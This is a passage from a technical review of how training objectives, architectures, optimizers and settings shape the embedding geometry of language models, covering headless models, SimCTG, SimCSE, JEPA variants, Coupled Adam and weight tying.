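Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023), in *Headless Language Models*, trained models that have no unembedding matrix. Each hidden state has to pick out the input embedding of the correct token, and the wrong answers come from the other tokens in the batch. Suppose a batch has $K$ positions to predict. For each position $i$, the model computes the last hidden state $h_i$ and looks up the input embedding $e_i$ of the correct token. It then multiplies $h_i$ with all $K$ of these embeddings and minimizes

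$$L = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{\exp(h_i \cdot e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(h_i \cdot e_j)}.$$

If the pie sentence were the whole batch, the loss would compare the hidden state at "apple" with the sentence's seven words instead of the whole vocabulary, and "pie" would be the correct match. Training takes less compute with fewer candidates. In the headless version of BERT, the loss compares each hidden state with about 1,200 candidates (15% of 64 sequences of 128 tokens) instead of 50,000.

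After training on the same amount of text, the headless MLM model scored 83.3 on GLUE and had used 444 GPU hours, while an ordinary MLM model scored 82.4 and had used 989. The headless model also trained with batches twice as large, which may account for some of the difference.

The causal version, a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, generates text poorly before fine-tuning. When Godey and colleagues used its input embeddings as output vectors, its perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 524, against 170 for an ordinary model. After they fine-tuned it with CLM on less than 2% of the training data, its perplexity fell to 154, and it predicted 22.2% of the last words correctly, compared with 19.5% for the ordinary model. But it was still slightly worse than the ordinary model at predicting held-out text from the training corpus.

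The choice of wrong answers probably explains the poor start. Tokens appear in a batch in proportion to their frequency, so common tokens serve as wrong answers more often. With a large batch, the best score for token $w$ in context $c$ is therefore

$$h_c \cdot e_w = \log \frac{p(w \mid c)}{p(w)} + \text{a constant for each context},$$

whereas CLM requires $\log p(w \mid c)$ without the division by $p(w)$. Suppose "the" is 1,000 times as common as "grandma", but both are equally likely in some context. The headless model then has to give "grandma" a score 6.9 higher. If we read its scores as ordinary predictions, "grandma" comes out 1,000 times as likely as "the".

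The headless loss thus removes two suspected causes of anisotropy. It doesn't reward a bias towards frequent words, which ordinary models can store in a common offset. It also never pushes away tokens missing from the batch, whereas CLM pushes the output vectors of rare tokens away at almost every position. If either cause matters, headless models should be more isotropic than ordinary ones.

The only geometric result, however, is that the input embeddings of synonyms had a higher average cosine in the headless models than in the ordinary ones, by 0.014 for the MLM and about 0.07 for the causal model. Without a figure for random pairs, we can't tell whether only synonyms moved closer together or all embeddings did. The second is possible because adding the same vector to every embedding changes all the scores in a context equally, which doesn't affect the loss. The causal comparison is also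 less informative if the ordinary model kept Pythia's untied weights, because its input embeddings were then never used as prediction targets.

### Pushing GPT-2's token vectors apart

Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*, acted on the hidden states directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia articles with the usual CLM loss plus a second term, and named the method SimCTG. For a text with last hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the added term is

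$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \max\big(0,\; \rho - \cos(h_i, h_i) + \cos(h_i, h_j)\big).$$

A vector's cosine with itself is 1, so each term is the amount by which $\cos(h_i, h_j)$ exceeds $1 - \rho$. The best margin tested was $\rho = 0.5$, which penalizes only cosines above 0.5. Two tokens with a cosine of 0.95, a typical value in GPT-2 small, incur a penalty of 0.45. The term has no matching pairs, so it can't reward closeness in meaning, and it even pushes apart two occurrences of the same word.

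SimCTG clearly lowered the average cosine between tokens in the last layer but left it about the same in the middle layers. Perplexity improved slightly, from 24.3 to 23.8, so GPT-2 small can predict well without its narrow cone. Lowering the cosine may have required little more than an adjustment to the final layer normalization, the step that makes Pythia's last layer isotropic.

Su and colleagues argue that anisotropy is an underlying reason language models get stuck in loops, but their own results don't support this. The table shows the share of two-token sequences in the generated text that repeat earlier ones. In human text, that share is 3.9%.

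| Way of choosing tokens | GPT-2 small with CLM | GPT-2 small with SimCTG |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 69.2% | 67.4% |
| Beam search (most likely sequence) | 71.9% | 70.3% |
| Nucleus sampling (random draw from the likely tokens) | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| Contrastive search | 44.2% | 3.9% |

With the first three methods, the more isotropic model repeats itself almost as much as the less isotropic one. Only contrastive search, which Su and colleagues introduced alongside SimCTG, benefits substantially from the added isotropy. It takes the few most likely tokens and lowers each one's score according to its highest cosine similarity with any earlier token. If nearly all cosines are around 0.95, every candidate gets about the same penalty, so the penalty barely affects which token is chosen.

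GPT-2 large is isotropic even without SimCTG, by the measure in *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation*. Contrastive search works on it without extra training, with a diversity score of 93%, where 100% means no repetition. Always picking the most likely token scores only 5%. An isotropic last layer therefore helps a method that uses cosines, such as contrastive search, but it doesn't stop the model from predicting repetitions.

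### Contrastive training after pretraining

SimCSE also further trains a pretrained model, in this case BERT. Gao and colleagues trained it on a million Wikipedia sentences to match two encodings of the same sentence made with different dropout masks. Their second version uses 314,000 sentence pairs that people had written for tests of logical inference. It matches a sentence with one that follows from it, and uses a sentence that contradicts it as an additional non-match. The table gives average scores on seven semantic similarity tests.

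| Sentence vectors | BERT base | RoBERTa base |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, averaged hidden states | 56.7 | 56.6 |
| Pretrained model with whitening | 66.3 | 61.7 |
| SimCSE, dropout pairs | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| SimCSE, labelled pairs | 81.6 | 82.5 |

Whitening subtracts the mean vector and rescales the principal directions to equal variance, without further training the network. It gives BERT about half of the improvement that SimCSE achieves with dropout pairs, and RoBERTa about a quarter. The rest can't come from equalizing the variances alone, since whitening already does that, so SimCSE must also change which sentences are close together.

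Gao and colleagues tracked alignment and uniformity during training. They measured alignment on sentence pairs that people had rated above 4 out of 5 for similarity. Pretrained BERT had good alignment but poor uniformity, and SimCSE greatly improved uniformity while keeping alignment steady. However, BERT's good alignment is partly a by-product of the cone. If every pair of sentences has a cosine similarity of 0.9, even unrelated sentences have a squared distance of only 0.2.

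Experiments with SimCSE's dropout show that a loss can spread vectors evenly while making them worse at capturing meaning. With ordinary dropout, SimCSE scored 82.5 on the development set of one similarity test. It scored 71.1 with no dropout and 43.6 with the same dropout pattern for both copies of a sentence. In the last two cases the copies are identical, so matching them teaches the model nothing, and the loss only pushes different sentences apart. Uniformity still improved greatly, but alignment deteriorated sharply.

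Developers also use contrastive training to turn large causal models into text embedders, whose vectors are used for search and comparison. LLM2Vec (2024), for instance, applies masked next-token prediction and then SimCSE. At least two objectives therefore shape a text embedder's geometry, so it is weak evidence of the pretraining objective's effect.

### Similar retrieval with very different average cosines

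In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) measured average cosine and effective rank before and after contrastive training. They took an encoder already trained on a billion sentence pairs and fine-tuned it with InfoNCE to match synonyms with each other and words with their dictionary definitions. Most versions also learned from *hard negatives*, wrong definitions that closely resemble the right one, such as a copy with "not" inserted. A separate loss treats each hard negative as a binary classification of whether the word and definition match.

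Each text's vector came from either the last layer or a weighted average of the last four. The final column shows how often the right definition was among the top ten results for a word.

| Layers | Training | Average cosine | Effective rank | Right definition in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | None | 0.126 | 247 | 55.2% |
| Last | InfoNCE and hard negatives | 0.012 | 247 | 65.4% |
| Last four | None | 0.303 | 177 | 39.2% |
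| Last four | InfoNCE only | 0.166 | 194 | 65.7% |
| Last four | InfoNCE and hard negatives | 0.015 | 239 | 65.1% |

In the last layer, training cut the average cosine by a factor of ten and left the effective rank unchanged. Mohr and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganizes the space without expanding it. A simpler description is that the vectors lost most of their common offset, which changes the average cosine but hardly affects the spread around the mean. The offset shrank from 0.38 to 0.11 times a vector's typical distance from the mean, as calculated with the offset formula.

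The conclusion doesn't hold for the average of four layers, where the effective rank rose from 177 to 239. Mohr and colleagues' theoretical argument shows only that the number of coordinates (768 in this encoder) stays fixed. The effective rank was far below 768, so it could still increase.

Hard negatives had a larger effect on the geometry than InfoNCE did. This may be because InfoNCE depends only on differences between cosines, whereas a yes-or-no loss depends on the cosines themselves and can penalize a shared offset that doesn't change InfoNCE. Mohr and colleagues also trained a version that includes the hard negatives in InfoNCE as ordinary non-matches. If this explanation is right, that version should have a higher average cosine.

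The models in the last two rows of the table differ only in whether they were trained with hard negatives. Their average cosines differ by a factor of eleven, but they find the right definition about equally often. Hard negatives did raise the score for telling correct definitions from negated ones, from 0.53 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing. However, the test used the same rule for inserting "not" as the training. All these results come from one training run per version.

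The effect was again concentrated near the output. In the starting encoder, the average cosine was between 0.45 and 0.50 in layers 5 to 11 but only about 0.15 in layer 12. Fine-tuning lowered the average further in layer 12 and raised it in earlier layers.

### Predicting vectors instead of tokens

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) predicts vectors for the missing parts of a text instead of the missing words. One encoder reads the text with gaps, and a second encoder reads the complete text. A small predictor network uses the first encoder's output to predict the second encoder's vector at each gap. The second encoder's weights are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's weights and are not updated by gradient descent.

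This loss uses no output vectors or non-matching examples. If both encoders gave every text the same vector, the prediction would be perfect and the loss would be zero. The moving average makes this collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, argue that text makes collapse especially tempting because many words can fit the same gap. Suppose "the best apple" continues with "pie" 60% of the time and "cake" 40%. A predictor that minimizes squared error has to output the weighted average of the two vectors. If these have length 1 and cosine $c$, the expected error is

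$$2 \cdot 0.6 \cdot 0.4 \cdot (1 - c).$$

If the vectors for "pie" and "cake" are perpendicular, the lowest error any predictor can reach is 0.48. The encoder can reduce this to 0.048 by moving the vectors to a cosine of 0.9. MLM doesn't reward this change, because the model can assign each word its own probability and loses accuracy if it confuses them.

To test this, Dinh and Vo trained a BERT-sized encoder on 100,000 web sentences using only vector prediction. The effective rank of its representations on held-out text, computed from variances, was about 4.7 for much of training but fell to 1.57 by the end, which means the representations lay close to a single line. Five runs on different samples of text all showed this pattern. In a similar model trained on images, the effective rank grew during training and levelled off at about 4.7 to 4.85.

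The learning rate may have contributed to the collapse. It rose for the first 10 of 15 epochs and was still rising when training became unstable at step 9,340 of about 21,000. Dinh and Vo chose this slow rise because the text model collapsed sooner without it. The image model also differs from the text model in size and masking, so the comparison can't show that language itself is the cause.

They then trained several encoders on 3 million sentences, froze them and tested their vectors. The encoder trained on vector prediction did no better than guessing, scoring 50.0% on two-class film reviews and 33.3% on a three-way inference test. BERT trained with MLM scored 81.9% and 59.7%. BYOL, which also predicts vectors without non-matching examples, failed on film reviews too when words were missing (50.2%), but reached 61.8% when other words replaced them. This fits the idea that the gaps left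 by missing words cause the failure.

Vector prediction can work on text. *data2vec* (2022) learns by predicting vectors for masked input, and according to the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), it gets competitive results on language as well as on images and speech.

### Adding vector prediction to MLM

A token-prediction loss can guard against collapse, because a model with the same hidden state everywhere can't tell which word is missing. Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*, trained two encoders on Wikipedia with the same architecture and computing budget, one with MLM alone and one with the combined loss

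$$\lambda L_{\text{JEPA}} + (1 - \lambda) L_{\text{MLM}},$$

where $L_{\text{JEPA}}$ is one minus the cosine between predicted and actual vectors. For the JEPA part, the model sees blocks of text and predicts the vectors of other blocks.

Boukhari reports a uniformity of −0.16 or lower for the combined model and about −0.05 for the MLM model. (With mean pooling, one of the five datasets gives −0.134.) On this scale, 0 means that all vectors coincide and about −4 is an even spread. The table also gives the cosine that each score would imply if it were the same for every pair of texts:

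| Texts | MLM: uniformity | Implied cosine | MLM and JEPA: uniformity | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | −0.052 | 0.99 | −0.160 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | −0.053 | 0.99 | −0.134 | 0.97 |
| Inference (MNLI) | −0.063 | 0.98 | −0.169 | 0.96 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | −0.079 | 0.98 | −0.314 | 0.92 |
| Similarity (STS-B) | −0.067 | 0.98 | −0.202 | 0.95 |

Both models' representations occupy very narrow cones, and the combined model's is only slightly wider. On film reviews, the combined model's implied cosine similarity is 0.96, the same value that Wolfe and Caliskan found for words in GPT-2's top layer. The models differed most on CoLA with attention pooling, which weights some tokens more than others. Their scores were −0.955 and −0.083, but even −0.955 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.76.

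The direction of the effect is surprising, because nothing in the JEPA loss pushes vectors apart and a narrower cone would make it easier to minimize. Boukhari credits the JEPA loss with preventing collapse, but the balance between the two losses may be responsible. The model learns $\lambda$, so it can lower the total loss by giving more weight to the smaller loss. The JEPA loss can't exceed 2, while the MLM loss starts near $\log 30{,}522 \approx 10.3$, which favours a growing $\lambda$ and thus less training on MLM. Runs with several fixed values of $\lambda$ would show whether the balance matters.

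The change in geometry had little effect on how well the models captured meaning. On the semantic similarity test, the combined model had a rank correlation of 0.281 with human ratings and the MLM model 0.283. On film reviews, linear classifiers scored 67.6% with the combined model and 68.7% with the MLM model. Both models trained for only three epochs and score far below BERT, so longer training could change these results.

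### Matching two versions of the same content

In larger models, researchers have mostly added vector prediction to a token-prediction loss instead of using it alone. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, use pairs of texts with the same content, such as an English description and the matching piece of code. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{CLM}} + \lambda\, d\big(\text{Pred}(\text{Enc}(\text{text})),\, \text{Enc}(\text{code})\big),$$

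where Enc is the last hidden state of the final token and $d$ is a distance based on the cosine. The language model also serves as the predictor. It reads a few special tokens after the description, and its hidden state at the last of them is the prediction. An attention mask stops the description and the code from attending to each other, so the model can't copy the answer.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to turn English descriptions into regular expressions (patterns for searching text). The model produced the right expression 52.0% of the time with CLM alone and 71.1% with the LLM-JEPA loss added. The next-token loss was nearly the same either way, but the distance between matching vectors shrank only when the loss included it. We would expect this if CLM leaves much of the geometry undetermined. The comparison somewhat favours LLM-JEPA, because they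 tuned the learning rate for plain CLM and then tried 20 further combinations of settings for LLM-JEPA.

Training from random weights on the same small dataset gave a smaller gain, from 54.4% to 60.6%. In another experiment, a model was pretrained on groups of five paraphrases to predict the vector of the next paraphrase from the current one. This improved results on film and business reviews after fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning used only CLM.

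According to the survey of alternatives, the method's main limitation is that it needs natural pairs. In *Semantic Tube Prediction*, the same three researchers avoid this need by assuming that the hidden states of a text follow a path that is nearly straight over short stretches. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026) creates two versions of one text for a diffusion language model by hiding few tokens in one and many in the other, and relies partly on the diffusion loss to prevent collapse. In *ER-JEPA*, Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) store earlier pairs and train on them again, which gave better results than LLM-JEPA on four datasets.

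The geometric evidence for LLM-JEPA concerns only the differences between matching vectors. Huang and colleagues subtracted each code vector from its text vector and computed the singular values of these differences. The 100 largest were several orders of magnitude smaller than after ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that the mapping from text to code lies in a narrow subspace. But if all the singular values shrink by a similar factor, the differences have become shorter without being confined to fewer directions. The differences would also become shorter if all the vectors, including those of unrelated text and code, moved towards a single point. Comparing the differences between matching pairs with those between random pairs would distinguish a better match from this kind of partial collapse.

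## Same objective, different geometry: architecture, optimizer and settings

Models trained with the same objective often have different geometry, so the objective alone doesn't determine it. The architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and the length of training can all change how evenly vectors spread while the loss stays the same. Some of these factors are alternative explanations to the objective, because they would have much the same effect under any loss. Others change how training responds to the gradients of a particular loss, so their effect depends on the objective. Most of the evidence about optimizers and settings concerns the tables of input and output vectors, and hidden states don't always change with them.

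### Transformers for speech and images

Godey and colleagues argue that self-attention is a source of anisotropy. They measured hidden states in character-level language models, which have no rare word fragments, and in transformers for speech and images. The average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer of every speech model, even though wav2vec 2.0 is trained with a contrastive loss, HuBERT with masked prediction, and Whisper to generate transcripts from left to right. A common offset can therefore appear under all three kinds of objective, though some of it may reflect what all speech recordings have in common.

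The evidence from image models is weaker. Most of the convolutional networks, which have no self-attention, were isotropic. Even ConvNeXt was, though it lacks batch normalization, which would remove the mean. But two of the transformers were exceptions. MiT was isotropic, and ViT had a low average cosine in every layer, so self-attention doesn't always produce anisotropy. The comparison with convolutional networks is also imperfect, because Godey and colleagues had to flatten those networks' feature maps into vectors.

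In some models, such as HuBERT, the average cosine didn't correlate with the length of the mean vector across layers. Godey and colleagues take this as a sign that a common offset doesn't always explain anisotropy. However, the average cosine depends on the offset's length relative to that of the vectors, so the lack of correlation doesn't rule out an offset.

One experiment tested the architecture without training, using a single transformer block with BERT's random initial weights. The inputs were 16 sequences of 512 random vectors, with the same vector added to all of them. Whatever the length of the added vector, the average cosine between vectors was slightly higher in the output than in the input. One likely reason is that an untrained block attends almost equally to all positions, so attention adds nearly the same average to each of them. This effect is an alternative explanation to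 the objective, since it occurs before training. But it is small in one block, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it remains after training.

### Drifting queries and keys

Godey and colleagues also studied how attention changes during training, using saved checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of BERT reproductions. They averaged the query vectors and the key vectors of each attention head over 128 passages. During training, the average query and the average key came to point in the same direction in the first layers and in opposite directions in the last layers. Meanwhile, attention became sharper, putting more weight on a few tokens. They suggest that the drift makes sharp attention easier by making the products of queries and keys larger.

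Splitting the vectors into averages and deviations shows which part of the drift can do this. Let $q_i = \bar q + q_i'$ be the query at position $i$ and $k_j = \bar k + k_j'$ the key at position $j$. The attention score is then proportional to

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \underbrace{\bar q \cdot \bar k + q_i' \cdot \bar k}_{\text{same for every } j} + \bar q \cdot k_j' + q_i' \cdot k_j'.$$

The first two terms are the same for every position that token $i$ could attend to, so they cancel in the softmax. The growing product of the average query and the average key therefore can't sharpen attention by itself. The third term can, because it favours the same tokens whichever position is attending. If it raises one token's score by 3, every position gives that token about 20 times as much weight as before, relative to the others.

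A common offset in the hidden states would help produce such an average query. In the untrained block, adding a longer vector to all inputs made attention sharper. But BERT's query map also has a learned constant, which can produce an average query even if the hidden states are centred on the origin. Sharp attention therefore doesn't require anisotropic hidden states. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't proved that it does, and describe their evidence as correlational.

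This part of their account also isn't fully an alternative to explaining the geometry by the objective. A model learns sharp attention because it lowers the loss, and sharp attention may lower some losses more than others.

### Models without attention

A better test of the architecture is to replace attention but keep next-token prediction, as state-space models such as Mamba do. These models process text from left to right and update a fixed-size summary at each token.

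Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, compared the hidden states of two transformers, Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B, with those of the state-space models Mamba-1.4B and FalconMamba-7B, respectively. They ran the models on about 500,000 tokens of educational web text. In both pairs, the state-space model was far more isotropic. It had a higher IsoScore and a smaller share of variance in the top direction, and its effective rank was higher in all but the final layers. Llama 3 and Qwen2 resembled the other transformers. Even Pythia, whose last layer is unusually isotropic for a transformer, was much less isotropic than Mamba.

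Separately trained models could differ in other ways too, but Jamba2 gives evidence from within a single network. It is a hybrid in which attention layers alternate with stretches of Mamba layers, so all its layers share the same data, optimizer and loss. After each attention layer, the share of variance in the top direction rose and the effective rank fell. The Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed both changes. (The paper's text has the IsoScore rising after attention layers, which is probably a slip, since it would mean a more even spread.)

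This is the strongest evidence that architecture, rather than the objective, could explain the spread of hidden states. But the effect could come from only a few tokens with extremely long hidden states, like those in Qwen2.5, which can dominate the variance. Repeating the measurement without the longest vectors would show whether attention also changes the spread of ordinary tokens.

The two architectures matched much better in which tokens they placed close together. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found the ten nearest neighbours, by cosine similarity, of each of 10,000 tokens in both models. Layers at similar depths in Pythia and Mamba shared many of these neighbours. The models also represented facts similarly. For relations such as a person's occupation or a country's official language, linear classifiers needed about the same number of directions in both. Removing Pythia's dominant directions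 hurt these classifiers no more than removing Mamba's top directions.

The neighbourhoods also settled sooner than the spread. Pythia's neighbourhoods already matched Mamba's by step 5,000, about 4% of the way through Pythia's training, whereas its IsoScore and the share of variance in its top direction took about 25% of training to stabilize. This fits the theory of next-token prediction, in which accurate prediction constrains which contexts lie close together but does not determine the overall spread. The objective and the training text may explain the shared neighbourhoods, while the architecture may explain much of the difference in spread.

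### Why Adam moves the average output vector

The optimizer affects the output vectors more directly. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) traces the output vectors' common offset to Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models. The gradients for the output vectors sum to zero over the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent doesn't move the average output vector. Momentum doesn't change this, because a running average of gradients that sum to zero also sums to zero.

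For each token $w$, Adam keeps a running average $m_w$ of the gradient and another, $v_w$, of its square. Its update is

$$-\eta\, \frac{m_w}{\sqrt{v_w} + \epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The averages $m_w$ still sum to zero over the vocabulary, but Adam divides each of them by a different number. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured $v_w$ during training and found it roughly proportional to the token's frequency. A token that is 10,000 times rarer than another therefore takes steps about 100 times as large for the same gradient.

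Suppose plain gradient descent would move one common token's output vector 1 unit towards the hidden state $h$ and 100 rare tokens' output vectors 0.01 units each away from $h$. These moves cancel. If Adam makes the rare tokens' steps 100 times as large, each rare token's vector moves a full unit away. The total is then $1 - 100 = -99$, so the average of the 101 vectors moves almost a full unit away from $h$. If the hidden states share an offset, such shifts add up over many predictions.

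*Coupled Adam* replaces each $v_w$ with its average over the vocabulary. All tokens then have the same effective learning rate, so the updates cancel again. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk used this method for the embeddings and ordinary Adam for all other weights. The table gives the length of the mean vector divided by the average length of the vectors. The first three rows are averages over three runs of GPT-2-style models. The other rows are single runs of a newer architecture on different text, so their losses aren't comparable with those in the first three.

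| Parameters | Training tokens | Mean vector, Adam | Mean vector, Coupled Adam | Loss, Adam | Loss, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 5B | 0.67 | 0.01 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| 125M | 20B | 0.82 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 2.97 |
| 760M | 20B | 0.73 | 0.01 | 2.68 | 2.65 |
| 1.3B | 26B | 0.45 | 0.03 | 2.433 | 2.448 |
| 1.3B | 105B | 0.43 | 0.09 | 2.278 | 2.277 |
| 2.6B | 210B | 0.41 | 0.14 | 2.131 | 2.129 |

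Squaring these ratios gives a rough estimate of the average cosine, which falls from about 0.67 to 0.001 for the smallest model trained on 20 billion tokens. Only the optimizer changed, so this is good evidence that Adam causes most of the offset in these tables. Plain gradient descent with momentum on the embeddings also kept the mean near zero. With a well-chosen learning rate, it reached a lower loss than ordinary Adam on 20 billion tokens (3.00 against 3.03), but not as low as Coupled Adam's.

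The benefit for prediction is less certain in larger models. Coupled Adam slightly raised the loss of the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens, and made almost no difference with four times as much text. Some offset also remained, and grew with more training.

Adam acts through the objective here, because the loss has to push rare tokens away from the hidden states before Adam can enlarge those pushes. Masked prediction ends in the same softmax and has the same skewed word frequencies, so Adam should shift a masked model's output vectors too. This mechanism could help explain why GPT-2 and BERT are both anisotropic, but it doesn't obviously explain a difference between them. It also concerns the embedding table, and Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk didn't measure hidden states.

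### An offset the loss can't detect

Adding the same vector to every output vector doesn't change the predictions, so the next-token loss doesn't depend on the average output vector. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) subtract that average from every output vector after each training step. They point out that this doesn't change the loss or the gradients.

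The offset matters in practice because computers round numbers. A large offset can produce very large scores, which leave less precision for the differences between them. If one token has a score of 128.5 and ten others have scores of 128, the first should have a probability of 0.142, but if the computer rounds its score to 128, it gets 0.091. Such errors can make training fail late in a run, especially at high learning rates.

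Stollenwerk and colleagues trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, from 0.0003 to 0.3. For each model, they measured how far the loss rose above its best value at each rate, then averaged the results. For the largest model with untied weights, the average rise was 0.41 with no intervention, 0.11 with z-loss (a common penalty on large scores) and 0.06 with centring. Without centring or a penalty on the mean, the mean output vector became much longer at high learning rates. The learning rate can therefore determine much of the average cosine between output vectors, even when the architecture, data, optimizer and loss are the same.

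If centring the output vectors leaves the predictions unchanged, removing the offset can't by itself explain why Coupled Adam lowered the loss in the smaller models. The new step sizes for individual tokens are a more likely reason. However, the GPT-2-style models used tied weights, so removing the offset from the output vectors also removed it from the input vectors, which can affect predictions.

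### Tied and untied weights

Weight tying uses the same vectors for input and output, so any offset that training gives the output vectors is also part of every token's first hidden state. With untied weights, the output vectors can drift without moving the input vectors.

Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B to test whether a tied table is shaped more by its input role or its output role. The two versions have the same core architecture but were trained on different versions of a dataset. After the researchers fitted a linear map from each untied table to the tied one, the average cosine between matching tokens was 0.72 for the untied output table and 0.53 for the untied input table. Comparing GPT-Neo (tied) with Pythia (untied) gave 0.64 for the output table and 0.51 for the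 input table.

A common offset could inflate these figures, because two tables with large offsets can look similar once a map aligns the offsets. But tied tables also shared more nearest neighbours with untied output tables than with untied input tables, and an offset should affect this comparison less.

Lopardo and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the size of the gradients. In the first 1,000 steps of training a tied model, about 70% of the total gradient norm came from the table's role in the output. To test this explanation, they multiplied the gradients from the input role by five. After 10,000 steps, the similarity to the untied input table had risen only from 0.216 to 0.222, and the similarity to the output table had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. If the original shares were 30% and 70%, the input role should now have supplied about 68% of the gradient, yet the table was still much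 more similar to the output table. These changes were in the expected direction, but they were tiny and came from single runs. Gradient size therefore seems to explain only a small part of the resemblance.

Researchers also disagree about whether tying makes vectors less isotropic. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that tying causes the offset that remains under Coupled Adam, and cite the isotropy of Pythia, which has untied weights. Kulkarni and colleagues found the opposite in small models that differed only in tying. In their 75-million-parameter model, the average cosine between output vectors was 0.56 with tied weights and 0.66 with untied weights, and the two smaller sizes showed the same pattern. They suggest that tying helps keep tokens distinguishable because the same vectors also have to serve as inputs.

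The two results may be compatible, since the evidence from Pythia concerns the last hidden states and not the output table. Untied weights could let the output vectors drift further while the hidden states stay isotropic. Checking this would require measuring the output vectors and the hidden states in the same tied and untied models.

The effect of weight tying on geometry is only partly independent of the objective. Tying links the first hidden states to the output vectors under any token-prediction loss, but the size of the offset it transfers between them depends on the loss and the optimizer.

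### Batch size and weight decay

Kulkarni and colleagues tested ordinary training settings more systematically. They trained 108 small OLMo-style causal language models with 4 to 75 million parameters outside the embeddings. Each of the six model sizes had 18 variants, which differed in batch size, weight decay, learning rate and amount of training text.

The effective rank of the unembedding matrix varied widely, even between models that predicted about equally well. It ranged from about 10% to 80% of its maximum among the smallest models with a loss of around 6.5, and from 40% to 80% among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5. The next-token prediction objective therefore doesn't determine even the approximate effective rank of this matrix.

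Larger batches and stronger weight decay both raised the effective rank. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens dominate the updates in small batches and push the output vectors in similar directions. Large-batch training also makes fewer updates, so the matrix may still be close to its random starting point, where the effective rank is high. With 8 billion tokens, a batch of 32 sequences allows about 122,000 updates and a batch of 512 about 7,600.

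The experiment on the amount of text has a similar problem. Models trained on more text had a higher effective rank, but their batches were also larger, because Kulkarni and colleagues kept the number of updates roughly the same. Either change could be responsible. Changing the learning rate or the training corpus had little effect. In the 28-million-parameter model, the effective rank was 74% with the Pile and 75% with C4, a corpus of web text.

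Much of the variation in effective rank may come from the common offset. Kulkarni and colleagues compute the rank without subtracting the mean, so a large offset lowers it. Their standard 28-million-parameter model has 384 dimensions, and the average cosine between its output vectors is 0.79. If the vectors were spread perfectly evenly around the mean, an offset of that size would give an effective rank of about 79% of the dimensions, and the measured value is 74%. For the smallest model, the same calculation gives 54%, and the measured value is 49%.

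This would also explain the effect of weight decay. When the weights are untied, the loss doesn't depend on the average output vector, so weight decay can shrink the offset without changing the loss. Centring the matrices before computing the effective rank would show how much of the effect remains. If the offset is responsible, these settings mostly act through the objective, because they change how far the loss gradients can move the output vectors.

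Hidden states were much more stable. Kulkarni and colleagues measured the final-layer hidden state at the last token of each text. The average cosine between these states was generally low and hardly changed with batch size or weight decay. Their effective rank also stayed nearly the same across batch sizes, though it rose under strong weight decay. In CLIP models, by contrast, Char and colleagues found that stronger weight decay usually made caption vectors less uniform, so the effect of weight decay may depend on the objective or the model.

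Architecture may also affect the unembedding matrix. Late in training, the effective rank of Pythia-14M's unembedding matrix drops sharply and the model's predictions get worse. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a model with the same configuration, except that its blocks apply attention and the feed-forward network in sequence instead of in parallel, and neither problem occurred. They suspect that the parallel design causes the problems, but they compared only one pair of models, so other differences between the two training runs could be responsible.

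All these models are very small, and batch size affected effective rank less in the larger ones. The results therefore can't show how much these settings matter for models with billions of parameters.

### Three phases in one training run

Even within a single run, the spread of hidden states doesn't change steadily. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed the hidden state at the last token of each text through checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia, with up to 12 billion parameters. They computed its effective rank from centred variances, so a common offset doesn't affect the result. They found three phases:

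- **Collapse:** while the learning rate is still rising at the start of training, the hidden states quickly concentrate in a few directions, and the model produces repetitive text.
- **Expansion:** the effective rank then grows by a factor of two to three. During this phase, the model's predictions increasingly match the frequencies of short word sequences in the training text.
- **Compression:** the variance becomes concentrated in the strongest directions again, and the effective rank falls, although the loss keeps improving.

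The same pattern appeared in intermediate layers and in models below 1 billion parameters. OLMo-2 7B showed signs of another expansion and compression later in training. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also saw the effective rank of Pythia-1.4B rise and then fall. Two released models with the same objective could differ in effective rank by a factor of two or more if their training stopped in different phases.

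To find the cause, Li and colleagues studied a toy model with a linear feature extractor and a softmax over several classes, which went through the same phases during gradient descent. Common classes separate first, and the feature space expands. When the model later learns to separate rare classes, it has no spare dimensions for them and reuses existing directions. The strongest directions grow fastest, so the effective rank falls.

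Compression disappeared when all classes were equally common or when there were enough dimensions for every class. It also disappeared when Li and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with squared error, and the features instead spread out steadily and then levelled off. The phases in the toy model therefore result from cross-entropy combined with skewed class frequencies and too few dimensions, so training time isn't a separate explanation from the objective there.

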